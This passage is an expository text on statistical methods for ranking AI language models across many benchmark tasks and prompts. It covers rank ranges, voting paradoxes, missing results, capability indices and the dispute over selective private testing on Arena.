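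The evaluator also has to decide whether the tasks are the only ones that matter or a sample from many similar ones. This choice determines the unit of analysis, which is whatever the calculation treats as sampled, and can greatly change the width of the intervals.

### Three kinds of correlation

In discussions of multi-task results, "correlation" can mean three different things, and each affects a different interval.

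| What goes together | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' marks on the same item | Both models fail the same hard questions | Narrows the interval for the gap between the models, but not the interval for either score |
| Abilities across tasks | The better model at law is usually better at medicine too | Narrows the range of ranks to expect on a new task, but not the intervals within one task |
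| Items within a task | A model that is weak at law gets many law questions wrong | Widens the interval for an average if the tasks are a sample |

To see the sizes involved, suppose that two models answer 100 questions in each of 57 subjects. Within a subject, a model's marks have a variance of 0.2. The models disagree on 20% of the questions, so their paired differences also have a variance of about 0.2. A model's accuracy varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 15 points. The gap between the models varies by only 5 points, because a hard subject is hard for both. With $T$ subjects and $m$ questions in each, the standard error of an average is

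$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{subject}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Tm}}$$

The term for subjects drops out if these 57 are the only ones of interest. The 95% error bars are then:

| Quantity | Subjects fixed | Subjects sampled |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | ±1.2 points | ±4.1 points |
| Gap between the models | ±1.2 points | ±1.7 points |

A lead of 1.5 points is significant for these 57 subjects but not for the wider population of subjects. Adding questions to each subject reduces only the second term, so the error bar on the gap can't fall below 1.3 points without more subjects. If A's lead were the same in every subject, the first term for the gap would be zero, and the error bar would be the same whether the subjects were treated as fixed or sampled.

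### One set of answers, three rankings

Neuhof and Benjamini measured the effect of this choice on MMLU. They used PromptEval, a public dataset that records whether 15 models answered each question correctly under 100 different wordings. They drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, so that all subjects counted equally. This gave 570,000 marks per model. They then ran the same paired tests three times, changing only the unit:

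| Unit | Number of units | Rank ranges | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Almost a complete ranking | Which model did better on exactly these questions and wordings? |
| Subject | 57 | Wide overlaps, with three models that could be fourth, for example | Which model would do better on average across other subjects like these? |
| Wording | 100 | Narrow again | Which model would do better on these questions in other words? |

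A's average lead over B is the same in all three analyses. Only the estimate of its error changes, because each analysis assumes a different way of repeating the test. Each ranking is therefore correct for the kind of repetition it assumes, and it is a mistake to use it for a different kind.

Pooling the answers makes that mistake easy. If two models disagree on a quarter of their answers, 570,000 units give an error bar of 0.13 points on the gap between their scores. But asking one question in 100 wordings doesn't produce 100 independent questions. If wording made no difference, there would be only 5,700 independent results, and the error bar would be ten times as wide. The small error bar is safe to use only for the recorded answers, whose averages are already known exactly.

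The ranges for wordings are narrow because each wording's score is an average across 5,700 questions, so the score changes little from one wording to the next. To check that this wasn't due to having more wordings than subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 randomly chosen wordings, and the ranges stayed narrow.

They also ranked the models within single subjects. In clinical knowledge, several groups of models were distinct, while in virology the models were almost equivalent. In both subjects, the ranges were wider when the unit was the question rather than the wording, although there were 100 of each.

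Many orderings in the pooled ranking involve very small gaps. When Neuhof and Benjamini applied their 2-point margin, the ranges overlapped for all three units.

They also removed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative, meaning that at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three. Choosing subjects after seeing the results can bias the ranking, so they allocated 30% of the permitted error to the selection and 70% to the final ranges. This keeps the error rate within its limit, but the true score is now an average over 30 subjects instead of 57. If A leads by 4 points in those 30 subjects and ties in the other 27, removing the ties raises its average lead from 2.1 points to 4, which is not a reliable figure for someone who needs a model for virology.

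### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

Treating subjects as sampled gives an interval for the average over many new subjects. A user usually has one new task, and a model that is better on average may be worse on that one. The two-level method of Neuhof and Benjamini predicts a model's rank on a single new task:

1. On each task, compare the models with paired tests and work out every model's rank range, allowing an error rate of $\alpha$ for each range.
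2. For each model, list the best ranks from all the tasks in order, and do the same for the worst ranks.
3. With $N$ tasks and a further permitted error of $\beta$, let $k$ be $(N+1)\beta/2$, rounded down. The predicted range runs from the $k$-th smallest of the best ranks to the $k$-th largest of the worst ranks.

The true rank on a new task lies in the predicted range with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$. Suppose we also compute the model's rank range on the new task. If all the tasks come from the same source, the new range is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of $N + 1$, so its best rank is better than the $k$-th smallest with probability at most $k/(N+1)$, which is no more than $\beta/2$. The same bound applies to its worst rank at the other end. Adding the chance $\alpha$ that the new task's own range is wrong gives a total error probability of at most $\alpha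 + \beta$.

The proof assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from one population and that the new task comes from the same population. Benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way. A range based on school subjects guarantees nothing about a coding task, and a curated collection may leave out the awkward cases that users encounter.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which tests how well models make predictions from tables of data. The benchmark has 44 models and 51 datasets, and each dataset is a task. They set $\alpha$ to 5% and $\beta$ to 50%, so $k$ is 13. The guarantee is then 45%, which is much weaker than the guarantee for the intervals on most leaderboards. For a 90% guarantee, $k$ would be 1, and the predicted range would run from the best rank that any of the 51 datasets allows to the worst.

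The guarantee is conservative, though. In simulations with $\beta$ at 50% and 200 observations per task, the ranges contained 69–83% of the true ranks on new tasks. Increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60 hardly changed their width, because more tasks give a better estimate of how much a model's rank varies but don't reduce the variation.

On TabArena, the predicted ranges sometimes differed from the published Elo ratings. One tuned version of k-nearest neighbours, a very simple method, ranked above five other models by Elo, but every version of it was among the worst by predicted range. Two of the top models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical predicted ranges for different reasons. CatBoost, which uses decision trees, had wide ranges on most datasets, so the data often didn't determine its rank. RealMLP, a neural network, had narrow ranges on some datasets and wide ones on others.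 On a dataset about airline satisfaction, RealMLP's range had a width of 1 and CatBoost's had a width of 6.

Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing RealMLP over CatBoost for a new regression task (predicting a number) because its ranges are narrower on such tasks. But a narrow range shows only that a rank is well determined, so the choice should depend on where the range lies. The ranges on TabArena may also be too narrow, because the paired test treats the 9 or 30 rounds of cross-validation per dataset as independent even though they reuse the same data.

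For MMLU, they predicted each model's rank in 10 subjects from the other 47. The true ranks are unknown, so they checked whether the model's rank range in each new subject fell inside the predicted range. For every model, it did so at least 45% of the time on average. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a stable rank, while the ranks of most other models varied around the middle of the table.

The output is a separate range for each model. These ranges don't determine which models will rank above which on the new task, so they can't provide a partial order or a set of compatible rankings.

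### Requiring every task to agree

A leaderboard can avoid choosing weights by putting A above B only if statistical tests show that A is better on every task. For a single pair, this rule needs no correction for the number of tasks. If A is not better on some task, A can be wrongly put above B only if the test on that task is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction for the number of pairs is still necessary.

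The resulting partial order is valid for any non-negative weights. If A has the higher true score on every task, it also has the higher weighted average. The ranking by any such average is therefore one of the linear extensions.

But the rule orders very few pairs when there are many tasks. If A is truly better on 57 tasks and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, independent tests would all show it about three times in a million. On MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini found no detectable difference between the models in abstract algebra, so that subject alone would leave nearly all pairs unordered.

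The linear extensions can also include rankings that no weights would produce. Suppose there are two tasks and we know the true scores exactly: A has 10 and 0, B has 4 and 4, and C has 0 and 10. No model is better than another on both tasks, so all six rankings are linear extensions. If task 1 has weight $w$, the averages are $10w$ for A, 4 for B and $10(1 - w)$ for C. For B to come first, $w$ would have to be below 0.4 and above 0.6. The possible rankings are:

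| Weight on task 1 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | C, B, A |
| 40–50% | C, A, B |
| 50–60% | A, C, B |
| Above 60% | A, B, C |

The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of models. As weight moves from one task to the other, each pair of models swaps order at most once, so ten models can have at most 45 swaps and 46 strict rankings. If the two tasks rank the ten models in opposite orders, the partial order has 3,628,800 linear extensions.

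B may still be the best choice for someone who needs tolerable performance on both tasks. B ranks first when models are ranked by their weaker score, because its weaker score is 4 and the others' are 0. Every linear extension is the ranking under some rule that rewards a higher score on each task. The full set of linear extensions therefore suits readers who might use any such rule, but it is too large for readers who only take weighted averages.

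Leaderboards can narrow the set of compatible rankings by limiting the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark with a "weight family", the set of weights that users may request. If task 1 must have between 45% and 55% of the weight, A and C both rank above B, but A and C can still be in either order. The gap between two weighted averages changes linearly with the weight, so testing each pair at 45% and 55% is enough.

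*PerfArena* (2026), a leaderboard for the performance of AI-written code, uses a looser rule for measures such as speed and memory. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. On both of its benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra is the only model that no other model dominates. *PerfArena* concludes that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting, but this doesn't follow, because a faster model might use slightly more memory without the test detecting it. The test could have missed many such differences on one of the benchmarks, where only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differ significantly in memory use.

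The looser rule can produce a cycle. Suppose that on each of three measures a gap of 10 is significant and a gap of 5 is not. Model A scores 10, 5 and 0, model B scores 0, 10 and 5, and model C scores 5, 0 and 10. Then A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, so the result is not a partial order. Requiring certified superiority on every measure can't produce a cycle.

### Comparing the spread of scores

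If scores on different tasks are on a common scale, a leaderboard can order more pairs without fixing a single formula. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to do this for several datasets and quality measures at once. The method considers every way of assigning values to results that is consistent with what the measures mean. It places one model above another if the first model's average value across the datasets is at least as high under all of these assignments.

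In the three-model example, let a score of 0 have the value 0 and a score of 10 the value 1. A scores 10 on one task and 0 on the other, so its average value is ½. B scores 4 on both, so its average value is $u$, the value of a 4. If only the order of the scores has meaning, $u$ can be anything between 0 and 1, and A and B stay unordered. If the gaps have meaning too, the step from 4 to 10 must be worth more than the step from 0 to 4, so $u$ is less than ½ and A is above B. C has the same two scores as A, so it is equally good and also above B.

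A computer can check a pair with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. It finds the permitted values least favourable to A, and if A's average is still at least as high as B's, A is above B. With a single numerical score, the method only compares averages. It is more useful when some measures are numerical and others, such as a rating for how easy a model is to interpret, provide only an order.

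The relation is transitive, allows models to be incomparable, and does not depend on which other models are on the list. It has a tuning parameter, the smallest difference in value that counts, and raising it allows the method to order more pairs. To account for the choice of datasets, Jansen and colleagues add a permutation test that treats the datasets as a sample, much as the MMLU study treated subjects. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) applies the same kind of dominance to decoding strategies, the rules by which a language model picks its next word.

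The method depends on a common scale, on which a score of 10 is worth the same on every task. If one task is much easier than another, someone has to adjust the scores first.

### Tasks as voters

Evaluators who doubt that scores on different tasks share a common scale often use only each model's rank on each task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates.

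In their example, nine tasks rank three models. Four tasks rank them 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. The majority results therefore form a cycle.

Some benchmarks avoid cycles by counting each model's wins against all the others. Here models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. Now add a fourth model that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. The original three keep the same order on every task, yet model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives model 1 one win too many, which doesn't affect the order.)

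Both problems are common in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied a version of MMLU that also records response time and answer length. Within each subject, they treated each measure's ranking of the models as a vote. They found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others.

They also identify conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model first and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested.

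Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's model rankings differ from task to task, the less stable its overall ranking is. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They searched for the mix of these changes that altered the overall ranking most. Across the seven benchmarks and three artificial or control cases, the correlation between differences in task rankings and instability of the overall ranking was 0.96.

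The Open LLM Leaderboard was among the least stable. When the weights of its six tasks could differ by a factor of 100 or more, the search reversed 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models. Even when no task could have more than twice the weight of another, it reversed 13% of the pairs and moved one model about 45 places. Score intervals don't show this, because they assume fixed weights.

Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting explains why a better formula won't remove the problem. If tasks are the voters and models are the candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one complete ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, giving no task total control, and ordering two models only by how the tasks rank those two. The rule that ranks A above B only when every task agrees meets all of these conditions except completeness, because it leaves two models unordered when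 tasks disagree about them. Under this rule, changing the weights or adding a model never reverses the order of two models, although correcting for the extra comparisons a new model brings may leave a previously certified pair unordered.

### When people disagree

Human votes raise the same difficulty, because a rating can be precise even when voters are deeply divided. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical groups of users choosing among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first group, 60% of users rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, users have ten different rankings between them, and each user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*.

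For every pair of models, both groups split 60 to 40 in favour of the one that comes first in the alphabet, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is *a* to *f* for both. With unlimited votes, the score intervals would shrink to zero width and leave this as the only compatible ranking. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second group finds their favourite, but 40% of the first group see only the three models they like least.

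Requiring all users to agree wouldn't reveal the difference either. Neither group is unanimous on the order of any two models, so all 720 rankings would be linear extensions for both groups, even though users in the first group hold only two of them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different requirement for the top of the table. A top $k$ is stable if, for every model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to all $k$ models in it. In the first group, the top three is unstable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*. Replacing *c* with *f* makes it stable.

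To see whether this matters in practice, they simulated users for 20 leading models on LMArena, with preferences clustered around the Bradley-Terry rankings from the 20 largest prompt categories. With tight clusters, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking had an unstable top four and top five. With very loose clusters, it had no unstable groups, because no large bloc of users shared a favourite outside the top. Their own ranking methods were stable in every case.

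The simulation assumes that users divide by prompt category and have consistent preferences, so it doesn't show how often Arena's real rankings are unstable. Vote totals for each pair of models can't show this either, because the two imaginary groups have identical totals. An evaluator would need several comparisons from the same person. The proposed methods collect these by choosing which models to show each user, so they can't run on existing votes.

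## Models tested on different prompts

Many leaderboards compare models that have not answered the same items. A developer may report only some benchmarks, a test run may crash partway through, and on Arena every visitor types a different request. Score intervals still produce a valid partial order in these cases, but only if each interval covers the same kind of true score. If one model's interval is for its score on easy items and another's is for its score on hard ones, comparing their endpoints means little.

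### How the prompts come to differ

How each model's prompts were chosen matters most. Testing models on different prompts adds only random error if the prompts were chosen by chance, but it adds bias if the choice was related to the model or to the prompts' difficulty. Error bars don't account for this bias.

| What differs between models | When it only widens the intervals | When it adds bias |
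|---|---|---|
| Wording of the same items | The evaluator draws the wordings at random | Developers pick the wording that suits their model |
| Random samples from one pool | Always | Never |
| Item sets that nobody drew at random | Only if the sets happen to be equally hard | Usually, by an unknown amount |
| Prompts that users choose | The site assigns models to prompts at random | Users pick the model too, or prompts change over time |

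Randomly chosen wording may add very little error. In the MMLU study, the rank ranges were narrow when wording was the unit of analysis. But a developer who tries many wordings and reports the best one gets a score that is too high, and testing more items with that wording won't correct it.

Separate random samples from one pool are also fair to every model. But the scores are no longer paired by item, which would make the error bar on the gap almost twice as long in the earlier 500-item example.

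Score intervals can give a false order when models are tested on non-random sets of prompts. Suppose two equally good models each solve 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. One takes a test with 800 easy and 200 hard items and scores about 82%. The other takes a test with 500 of each and scores about 70%. The usual error bars are ±2.4 and ±2.8 points, so the intervals put the first model well above the second. With ten times as many items, the intervals would be narrower and the false order would look even more certain.

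Arena is closer to random sampling. The site chooses two models for each request and hides their names, so users can't send easier requests to a particular model. Comparisons are less reliable between models that were on the site at different times, because the requests and voters may have changed in between. There is no such protection when users choose the model themselves, as they do in most apps, since programmers may favour one model and novelists another.

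### Bounds for missing items

Suppose an evaluator wants a model's accuracy on 1,000 items but has results for only 900, of which the model got 720 right. If it would have failed all 100 missing items, its accuracy is 720/1,000, or 72%. If it would have solved them all, its accuracy is 820/1,000, or 82%. The real figure lies between these two, whatever the reason for the missing results.

That range is enough for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator must add sampling error at each end. The 95% interval is 72 ± 2.8 points if every missing item is wrong and 82 ± 2.4 points if every one is right, so the combined interval runs from 69.2% to 84.4%. This interval contains whatever interval the complete results would have given, so its coverage is at least as high.

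This interval can be used in the partial order unchanged, because the overlap rule uses only the endpoints. The coverage theorem still applies, provided the sampling error at each end allows for the number of models. But the missing items make the model much harder to rank. With complete results and a score of 80%, its individual interval would be entirely above that of any fully tested rival scoring below about 75%. With 100 items missing, the rival would have to score about 66% or less. A longer test doesn't solve this if a tenth of the items are still missing, because the interval is then always at least 10 points wide.

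An evaluator who knows why the results are missing can sometimes narrow the range. If the run crashed on the longest problems, it may be reasonable to assume that the model would have done no better on those than on the rest. At most 80 of the 100 missing answers would then be right, so the range narrows to 72–80%. If a server failed at random moments, the 900 results are a random sample and the ordinary interval of 80 ± 2.6 points is valid. The evaluator could also count every unanswered item as wrong, which makes sense if failing to finish is a real fault. The score is then 72%, but it estimates a different true score, and the same rule has to apply to every model.

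### Cycles from unshared items

Another way to handle gaps is to compare each pair of models only on the items they share. This can fail completely. Suppose each of three models took two of three long tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Not tested | 70% |
| B | 80% | 90% | Not tested |
| C | Not tested | 80% | 80% |

Suppose model A beats model B by 90 to 80 on test 1, B beats model C by 90 to 80 on test 2, and C beats A by 80 to 70 on test 3. With thousands of items per test, all three leads would be far larger than their error bars. A compatible ranking would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

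The three results don't contradict each other, because each is about a different test. When all models answer the same items, A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, so a cycle is impossible. Here the leads can't be added this way, because B's 80% on test 1 and its 90% on test 2 are different quantities.

Averaging the available scores puts B first with 85%, and A and C tie at 80%. This ranking is not trustworthy, because B scored 10 points lower than A on the only test they share and was not run on test 3, where no model scored above 80%.

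Worst-case bounds avoid the cycle because they apply to a single true score for each model, its average over all three tests. A's missing score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so A's average lies between 53.3% and 86.7%. C has the same range, and B's is 56.7–90%. All three ranges overlap, so without further assumptions all six rankings are compatible with the data.

If the three tests were random samples from one pool, the comparisons would all concern the same true scores, and properly corrected significance tests would produce a cycle at most 5% of the time. A certified cycle is therefore strong evidence that the three tests measure different things, but the absence of a cycle is much weaker evidence that they measure the same thing. Suppose A beats B in law, B beats C in maths, and A and C have never taken the same test. Transitive closure would put A above C, although the results don't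 show how they compare in either subject.

### Filling the gaps with compatible rankings

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, use linear extensions to fill in missing results. On each task, they take the order of the tested systems and consider every complete ranking that keeps it. If a task puts A above B and C has no result, there are three such rankings: CAB, ACB and ABC. A is above C in two of them, so it gets two-thirds of a win over C, and B gets one-third. In general, the system in place $k$ among $n$ tested systems gets

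$$\frac{n + 1 - k}{n + 1}$$

of a win over each untested one. Two untested systems get half a win each. The method adds up every system's wins over all the tasks, a voting rule called the Borda count, and ranks the systems by their totals.

In the cycle example, each model ends up with three wins, so the method reports a three-way tie. But the results for individual pairs still form a cycle, in which A gets five-ninths of the wins against B, B gets the same share against C, and C gets the same share against A. Himmi and colleagues also compute a confidence interval for each pair's share and treat the pair as settled if the interval excludes one half. With enough data like this, all three pairs would be settled and no ranking would fit them.

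The method gives every compatible ranking equal weight, so it treats an untested system as average on the task, however well the system did on other tasks. With ten systems, it credits the untested one with 4.5 wins out of nine. Skipping the task therefore gains 4.5 wins for a system that would have come last and loses 4.5 for one that would have come first.

To test the method, Himmi and colleagues assembled more than 131 million scores. In one experiment, they randomly deleted scores from four collections of language tasks and measured how closely the new ranking matched the one from complete data. The method's rank correlation was more than 10 points higher than that of averaging the available scores, especially with 5% to 40% of the scores missing. The two methods also gave very different rankings, with correlations between them of 0.17 to 0.36. But the deletion experiment compared each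 method with its own complete-data ranking, so it measured stability, not accuracy. It also deleted scores at random, which is the least harmful kind of missing data.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and compares models that may have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

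$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 2 and 3. A model that scores 73% on the easier one ties with a model that scores 27% on the harder one, because both have a capability of 2.5.

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model–benchmark pairs. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they give too little overlap.

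The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but chose it for simplicity. The formula predicts the same order of models on every benchmark, which rules out cycles but introduces bias when models specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A Claude model tested mostly on coding would therefore tend to get an index that is too high.

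Epoch AI now publishes 90% intervals for the index, which it computes from 500 bootstrap samples. These were the top four models on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals allow all 24 orders of these four, and eleven models in the full table could be first.

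Some of this uncertainty may come from the scale rather than the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are set at 130 and 150 to fix the scale. GPT-5.1 scores close to GPT-5, and its interval is 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. If a bootstrap sample stretches the scale, it moves all the top models together. Comparing two models within each sample would remove this shared error and might establish the order of more pairs than the overlap rule does.

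### Rankings for one kind of prompt

If models have met different mixes of prompts, a leaderboard can estimate how each would do on the same kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues do this by letting the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the prompt. Model $i$'s strength on a prompt with features $x$ is

$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^\top \beta_i$$

where $\beta_{0i}$ is a baseline and $\beta_i$ contains the effect of each feature. In their main analysis, the features are ten tags, such as code or creativity, that a prompt either has or lacks.

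This ten-model analysis, mentioned earlier, used about 140,000 Arena votes. Grok-4 was first in every compatible ranking for prompts tagged "specificity", but its range for problem solving was 6–10. Combinations of tags gave even sharper contrasts. For complex coding prompts, Grok-4 was last in every compatible ranking and Qwen-Max had a range of 1–3. For creative prompts, Grok-4 was first in every compatible ranking and Qwen-Max had a range of 4–10. An overall ranking of these two models would depend heavily on how many prompts of each kind the voters wrote.

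These ranges rely on three assumptions. A chain of comparisons has to connect every model to every other, or there is no common scale. The effects of the tags must be additive, so that "code" helps a model by the same amount whatever other tags the prompt has. And the tags must capture every relevant difference between the prompts. If one model got harder coding requests than another, a "code" tag won't correct for the difference in difficulty.

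A second analysis used about 55,000 votes on five older models, with prompt length as the only feature. Its rank ranges have joint coverage for each length. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (pieces of words), one version of GPT-4 could only be first, another could only be second, and Vicuna-7b could only be last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's range was 1–5. The data don't determine how quickly each model's strength changes with length, and the resulting error grows as prompts get longer.

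Narrow categories also have too few votes. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) address this by using data from other categories. They assume that a few hidden abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain a model's strength in every category, and that each category gives these abilities different weights. With 30 models, 10 categories and three hidden abilities, they need to estimate 108 independent numbers instead of 290.

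They applied the method to 81,150 Arena votes and asked, for each category, whether the data could show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was inside or outside the top ten:

| Votes used | Sharing across categories | Each category separately |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 22% of cases settled | 4% |
| Half | 74% | 27% |
| All | 87% | 61% |

Sharing helps less with estimating the order when votes are plentiful. With half the votes, separate fits identified the top five slightly more accurately (an error of 0.198, compared with 0.221 for sharing).

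In the experiment, Li and colleagues treated the separate fits on all the votes as the truth, which favours separate fits. But they also used those fits to set the number of hidden abilities to three, which gave the sharing method information that an evaluator with few votes wouldn't have. Sharing is riskiest for a category in which the models rank in an unusual order, because it pulls that category's estimates towards the pattern in the others.

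### Publishing only the best variant

Even if every model gets comparable prompts, a leaderboard can be biased because developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer privately tests $k$ equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent and normal, the usual 95% interval contains the published variant's true score with probability $0.975^k - 0.025^k$:

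| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score, in standard errors | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 28% |

The interval has its usual width but is centred too high. With two variants, coverage is still 95%, but nearly all the intervals that miss the true score are too high. With 27, the error bar would have to extend 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96 to restore 95% coverage. A Bonferroni adjustment for the number of models would correct for this if all 27 variants appeared on the leaderboard, but readers can't adjust for variants they don't know about.

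Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect of picking the best one. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive, depending on how similar the variants are. In their scenarios, choosing the best of 27 related variants requires as much extra caution as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

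The correlation between the variants' overall scores depends on the unit of analysis. For five variants of a small Qwen model, it was 0.46 with items as the unit and 0.92 with MMLU's subjects. With 27 variants, these correlations would reduce the average excess from 2.0 standard errors to 1.5 for items and 0.6 for subjects.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the leads were significant, even before allowing for hidden variants. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants without any assumption about their similarity, and with up to 13 to 17 at the levels of similarity measured in public models. With 27, it would remain significant only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in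 the other estimates. Outsiders can't check these correlations because they never see the hidden variants. The calculation doesn't cover developers who use the benchmark results to create new variants.

Selection affects published models too, since whichever model comes first probably had some luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, found that this selection bias is largest with small samples, noisy data and near-ties. It also tested several resampling methods and found that some corrections overshoot. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a resampling correction to the score at every position on a leaderboard, but its rank intervals don't have joint coverage.

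### The dispute over private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before Llama 4's release in 2025, and Google tested 10. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best. The research team, led by Cohere, which also has models on Arena, tried this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

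LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping intervals, so their ratings gave no evidence of a real difference. This is correct because the error bar on the gap was about 30 points. But a developer who publishes only the higher rating benefits from such random differences.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a large gain in a simulation, but gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants are equally good. The margins in Arena's November table imply a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, and the highest of 50 equally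 good variants would be expected to score about 2.2 standard errors, or 13 points, above its true level.

Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for their true ratings and 6 points for the errors. The best of 27 will have a measured rating about 23 points above the family's average. About 17 of those points reflect real quality, and the other 6 are statistical error. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, and this argument applies to the 17 points.

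Fresh votes gradually reduce that error. If the published rating still includes the 3,000 votes used for the selection, an 11-point bias falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 1 point after 27,000. A rating from fresh votes alone would have no such bias. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. More than half of the bias could remain at that point if the earlier votes still counted.

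A separate complaint is that models are sampled unequally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. A model with ten times as many votes has an error bar about a third as long, but the extra votes don't inflate its rating.

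More votes also give a developer more Arena prompts to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, the model's true score on Arena is higher and its interval is correct, but the rating predicts the model's performance elsewhere less well.

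Removing old models can also bias comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts and opponents of its time, so its position relative to newer models depends on chains of comparisons with models that stayed longer. If users' prompts have changed, those chains connect results from different kinds of prompts. LMArena said it would mark retired models, which would at least show readers which ratings rest on older votes.
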